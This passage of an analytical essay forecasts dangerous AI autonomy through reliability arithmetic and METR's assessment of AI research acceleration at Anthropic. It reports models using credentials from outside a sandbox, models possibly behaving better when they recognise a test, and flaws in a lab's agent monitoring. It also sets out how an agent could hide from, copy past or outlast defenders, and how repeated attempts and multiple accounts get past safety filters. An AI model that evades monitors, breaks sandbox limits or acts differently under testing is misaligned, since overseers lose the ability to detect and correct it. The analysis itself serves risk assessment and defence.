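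The two groups of forecasts were also judged by different standards. A benchmark forecast comes true as soon as any laboratory reports the score, however expensive the model. Christiano's bet required companies to build fleets, get permits and open in ten cities. If he had bet on a public driverless service in a single city, he would have won in 2020, when Waymo opened in Phoenix. Similarly, if Steinhardt had asked when schools would let a model mark mathematics exams unsupervised, his forecasters might now look too optimistic.

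## What does this imply for forecasting dangerous autonomy?

AI safety researchers worry about agents that could do serious harm without a person directing each step. Such an agent might break into computer systems, improve AI faster than anyone can supervise, or keep running after its developers try to shut it down. Past forecasters expected products that had to work unsupervised to arrive earlier than they did, and much other progress to arrive later than it did. Forecasters could make both mistakes about dangerous autonomy, because some of the abilities it involves need high reliability and others need hardly any.

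### Which dangerous abilities tolerate failure?

| Ability | What a failure costs | Reliability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw in a program | Computing time | Very low |
| Improving a training method | One experiment | Low |
| Breaking into any of many poorly defended systems | Usually nothing | Low |
| Breaking into one well-guarded system | It may alert the defenders | Moderate to high |
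| Operating for months while people try to stop it | It may end the operation | Very high |
| Blocking dangerous requests | Someone gets dangerous help | Very high |
| Staying within the limits its users set | Damage that may be permanent | Very high |

An agent looking for flaws in a program can fail on almost every attempt and still succeed. If one attempt in 1,000 finds a flaw, 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and running the program usually confirms the flaw. Research on training methods is similar, but each idea needs an experiment, and experiments on the largest models cost too much to repeat thousands of times.

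Attacks become harder when a failed attempt can alert someone. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of getting into a system each time it tries. With unlimited tries, it will get in eventually. But if each failed try also has a 20% chance of leading the defenders to lock it out for good, its overall chance of getting in is only about 5%. That protects a single organisation fairly well, but an attacker that doesn't care which organisation it breaks into could try 1,000 of them and expect to get into about 50.

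Hiding for a long time takes far more reliability. An agent that avoids detection on 99% of days has a 2.6% chance of lasting a year. It needs 99.8% for about even odds and 99.99% for a 96% chance.

Copying could remove much of this protection. If 100 copies of the agent hid independently, each with a 2.6% chance of lasting the year, the chance that at least one lasted would be 92%. However, copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and defenders who catch one know what to look for in the others. Whether the copies fail independently can therefore matter more than how often each one fails.

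Some dangerous work is also slow to check. In biology, a plan that fails in the laboratory can waste weeks, so a team can't try thousands of them. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of biology exercises in which teams had 16 hours to complete a task with Mythos 5.2. In one exercise, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in time without the model. But no report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how new an idea was.

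### More attacks, not better ones

Cyberattacks in autumn 2026 provide some early evidence. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

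Unreliable agents that make attempts cheap would produce this result. If the cost of an attempt falls tenfold, an attacker with the same budget can break into about ten times as many poorly defended systems, even if the agents are no more skilful. Extra attempts don't help much against a system whose owner has fixed all the known flaws, because each attempt has almost no chance of succeeding. So the centre's statement shows that low reliability doesn't prevent harm, but not that agents can defeat competent defenders. People also chose the targets and ran the tools, so the statement is weak evidence about agents acting alone.

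### Safeguards have to work every time

A safeguard that fails once in 10,000 uses fails about ten times in 100,000 uses, and about 100,000 times in a billion. Attackers raise the failure rate by looking for the requests most likely to get through. If a filter stops 99% of their attempts, and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 300 has a 95% chance of getting at least one past it.

Companies can respond by making retries harder. If they ban an account after three blocked requests, each account has only a 3% chance of getting past the same filter, although an attacker with 100 accounts is back to 95%. They can also add a second filter. Two filters that each stop 99% of attempts would together stop 99.99%, but only if they fail independently, and a trick that gets past one may well get past the other.

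Monitoring an AI company's own agents is just as demanding, because an agent that wanted to avoid monitoring would need only one weakness in the system. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found vulnerabilities in the version in use up to 21 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has repaired the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

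An agent that stays within its limits most of the time isn't dependable. In a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment), Anthropic found that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside it in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

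The misbehaviour rate seems to have fallen quickly and then stalled. It dropped from 39% to 3.3% in about three months, slightly more than one nine, and then barely changed, to 3.1%. A heavy tail would produce this pattern if Anthropic had corrected a few common kinds of misbehaviour and left many rare ones.

But three figures can't show a stall. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 are not successive generations, since METR tested Opus 5.5 in September and had tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 by the 23rd of that month. Chance could also hide an improvement. If Anthropic used 1,000 scenarios, the results for the two newer models would differ by two scenarios.

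Anthropic could learn more by counting how many of the remaining incidents repeat a known kind, as developers could do to distinguish Koopman's two cars. A model that recognises a test might also behave better in it than in ordinary work, so the true rate in comparable situations could be higher than any of these figures.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during cybersecurity tests. Estimated risk can rise even when the average rate of misbehaviour falls, because one incident can reveal a kind of failure that nobody had included in the average.

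### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Automated AI research worries forecasters most because it could shorten the time to every other ability in the table. Agents can also help improve training methods even if most of their attempts fail, because a researcher can let them try 100 ideas, discard 99 and keep the one that works.

METR studied this inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined unpublished data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

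The published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index. Bot Mutiny reports METR's estimate that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about two years' progress at the old pace in one year. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

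Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's older models were, which would make the recent rise look too steep and mean that much of the doubling isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so its scores follow real ability more closely.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

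Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the question.

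METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work. It disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from the company, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. These are reasons for some caution, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR published a higher figure than its own staff had expected.

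Faster progress doesn't mean AI can do the whole job. In the assessment, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though some researchers saw "signs of life". In June, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. It reached a similar verdict on Mythos 5.2 in a summary published on 9 November, despite the model's gains on tasks with a checker. That summary gives METR's views as of 23 September, before it finished the longer assessment.

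A simple calculation shows how both findings can be true. Suppose that AI does a share *f* of researchers' work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. Then

speed-up of research labour = 1 / (1 − *f*)

When 90% of research work is automated, it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% it goes 100 times as fast, although researchers are still essential in both cases. Automation can therefore have a large effect even when it is well short of complete. The remaining work is probably mostly judgement, such as choosing which experiments to run.

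### Three readings of the same estimate

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI must much more than double the speed of researchers' work to double overall progress. Cotra had no part in her METR colleagues' assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

First, better models come partly from more training compute, and compute growth hasn't sped up. Software improvements must therefore account for the whole acceleration. If compute had supplied 40% of earlier progress, software would have to improve about 2.7 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra puts the plausible range at two to three times.

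Second, researchers need compute for experiments as well as ideas. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

pace of software progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute, a pace two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Useful ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so maintaining the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra estimates a roughly tenfold speed-up, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

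That agreement is weaker than it looks, because people often misjudge how much a tool helps them and Cotra's figure depends heavily on the starting estimate. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same assumptions give software progress 1.7 times as fast and less than three times as much labour before the third step. The result also depends on the square root, since researchers would need a smaller speed-up to produce the same progress if labour mattered more than compute.

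Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy, while the company said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

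In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) finds it fairly clear that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He separates this from whether progress would then keep accelerating, which depends on a loop in which better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models.

METR's findings made Davidson much more confident in the first link and slightly more confident in the third. The second link is the crux, because extra labour stops helping if experiments need compute that nobody has. Research has already doubled in speed without reaching that limit, which rules out the strongest versions of the objection, but the limit could still take effect later. Davidson thinks it "could go either way", though he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even without a loop.

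The most useful sceptical reading of METR's chart comes from *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), which redraws the chart in several ways and finds that the scores fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump from a larger class of models happens once. If it supplied much of the past year's gain, forecasters who expect the same gain next year will predict dangerous autonomy too early. Even on this reading, progress has sped up considerably, and Mowshowitz points out that a jump alone can't explain the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models.

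Many forecasters moved their forecasts earlier after the assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think an AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than the AI will probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows down. The most optimistic of them about the pace of progress had previously put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at 50%. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Paul Christiano, who lost his bets on driverless cars by expecting them too early, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

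These revisions are only partly independent, because they all respond to the same METR estimate. If that estimate is wrong, many of the new dates will be wrong too.

### How long would the extra nines take?

Suppose an agent now completes a task half the time. Under the half-life model, in which the chance of success halves with each fixed stretch of work, it needs a time horizon 69 times as long to complete the task 99% of the time. That is 6.1 doublings, which would take 22 months at METR's latest pace of one every 3.6 months. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, would take another 3.3 doublings, or about a year.

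The table shows how the wait changes under other assumptions. Except where a row states otherwise, horizons double every 3.6 months.

| Assumption | Months to 99% | Months to 99.9% | Months to 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life model | 22 | 34 | 46 |
| Half-life model, starting from the measured 80% horizon | 30 | 42 | 54 |
| METR's logistic curve | 45 | 68 | 91 |
| Half-life model, doubling every 7 months | 43 | 66 | 89 |
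| Half-life model, each doubling 10% quicker than the last | 17 | 23 | 27 |
| Half-life model, on messy work where horizons are 33 times shorter | 40 | 52 | 64 |

The second and third rows use Claude Opus 4.6's published horizons. Its 80% horizon is much shorter than the half-life model predicts, which adds eight months to the wait if that model holds beyond 80%. If the logistic curve holds instead, the wait for 99% reliability doubles, and each additional nine takes almost two years. But reasonable changes to METR's method bring the two horizons much closer together, which would remove most of the extra wait.

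A slowdown could matter more. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's early 2026 update, predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets. Companies can raise a small share quickly, but once the share is large, such training can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. METR's November estimate did not yet show the slowdown. If growth continued at the present pace for another year and then fell to METR's older rate of one doubling every seven months, the wait for 99% would be about 31 months.

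Faster growth most shortens the wait for the later nines of reliability. If AI research sped itself up so that each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the wait for 99.99% would fall from 46 months to 27. METR's assessment makes such a speedup more plausible, but a doubled rate of progress on AECI doesn't imply that time horizons will double twice as often, because the two measures are on different scales.

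The adjustment for judgement is the hardest to estimate. The last row applies Naam's comparison of benchmark horizons with those on OpenAI's internal work, and assumes that both grow equally fast. If horizons on messy work grow more slowly, the wait is longer than the table shows. For tasks such as choosing a research direction, nobody has a time horizon to start from, so the calculation can't give a date. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in the title of METR's November update that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

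The calculation also depends on an uncertain estimate of where agents stand today. METR (2026) estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The two ends are 3.5 doublings apart, or about a year of progress.

Agents take longer to become reliable at longer tasks. If horizons have followed the trend since February, the best agents should now complete tasks that take experts 80 hours about half the time. Reaching the same success rate on a month of expert work, about 167 hours, would take one more doubling, so agents would need about 26 months to reach 99% reliability on it.

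None of METR's tasks has an opponent who adapts, which is the condition that matters most for an agent evading human control. Suppose defenders also improve, and the rate at which they catch any given agent doubles every seven months. An agent horizon that doubles every 3.6 months without opposition would then double only every 7.4 months, and reaching 99% reliability would take nearly four years. If the defenders improved as fast as the agents, the agents would gain no reliability against them.

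### Does unreliability buy time?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and other general technologies that took decades to change the economy. They argue that AI will spread slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous, and they expect that a system will have to prove itself in less important decisions before people trust it with consequential ones. Driverless cars are one of their examples. On this view, slow progress through the last few percent of reliability gives people time to find failures, write rules and strengthen defences.

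Kapoor also helped write the Princeton study that found agents' reliability improving much more slowly than their accuracy. According to Newsroom America, he told MIT Technology Review after METR's November update that he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Epoch's tests on its own staff's work also support his view.

The argument is strongest when the people who decide whether to use a system are responsible for its failures. Hospitals, airlines and taxi regulators can insist on higher reliability. A criminal who sends agents against 1,000 companies doesn't care if 990 attacks fail. An AI company that uses agents for research also has good reason to accept frequent failures, because its staff can discard failed work before it causes harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to misuse is to strengthen defences outside the AI model. The UK's statement fits their view, because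 ordinary security would have stopped nearly all the attacks, but many organisations don't have it.

People who think unreliability will delay dangerous autonomy only briefly have a second argument, which doesn't depend on tolerance for failure. If AI agents' time horizons keep growing exponentially, three more nines of reliability would take about three years, much less than the time between Google's first driverless prototype and Waymo's first public service. Software agents can also practise on computers, whereas driverless-car companies had to collect data on the road.

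Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, adds a reason to expect AI's rapid gains on checkable work to extend to judgement tasks. He argues from those gains that AI research is next, and thinks systems may match the best human researchers within a couple of years or even a couple of months. Comparing AI research to mathematics favours a short timeline, though, because testing a research direction may take a company months and a large computing budget.

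Researchers could test the two sides' disagreement most directly by measuring reliability on ordinary, hour-long tasks. For an agent with an 80-hour horizon attempting 300 different tasks that each take a person 70 minutes, the half-life model predicts about three failures, and the logistic curve fitted to Opus 4.6 predicts about 29. A result near three would mean that high reliability follows soon after ability, and a result near 29 would favour Narayanan and Kapoor. METR would have to check the tasks carefully, since even a few faulty ones would add enough failures to hide a result near three.

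A controlled measurement of how much AI speeds up researchers would be almost as useful. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* counts a gain as fourfold only if AI helps Anthropic as much as having its employees do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post considers the fourfold gain Anthropic suggested very unlikely by this standard, but says convincing evidence of one would have moved its forecast for powerful AI much earlier. Cotra's figure of ten is far above that standard, so even a rough experiment could show whether she is close.

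Repeating METR's assessment in a year would help distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting acceleration. If progress fell back towards its old rate, the Mythos models would probably explain most of the doubling. If progress stayed at twice the old rate or rose further, and the estimate for all developers also rose, the case for a research loop would be much stronger. New benchmarks would make the test more informative, because models already score close to the maximum on many that Anthropic uses now.

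For dangers that require very high reliability, the best evidence would come from exercises in which agents try to operate undetected while skilled people hunt for them. Companies could publish how long the agents last and whether that time grows with each generation. If agents last only minutes even as they become able to complete months-long tasks when unopposed, their unreliability is giving defenders significant time. Defenders have much less time if agents last weeks, or if many copies can fail without exposing the rest.
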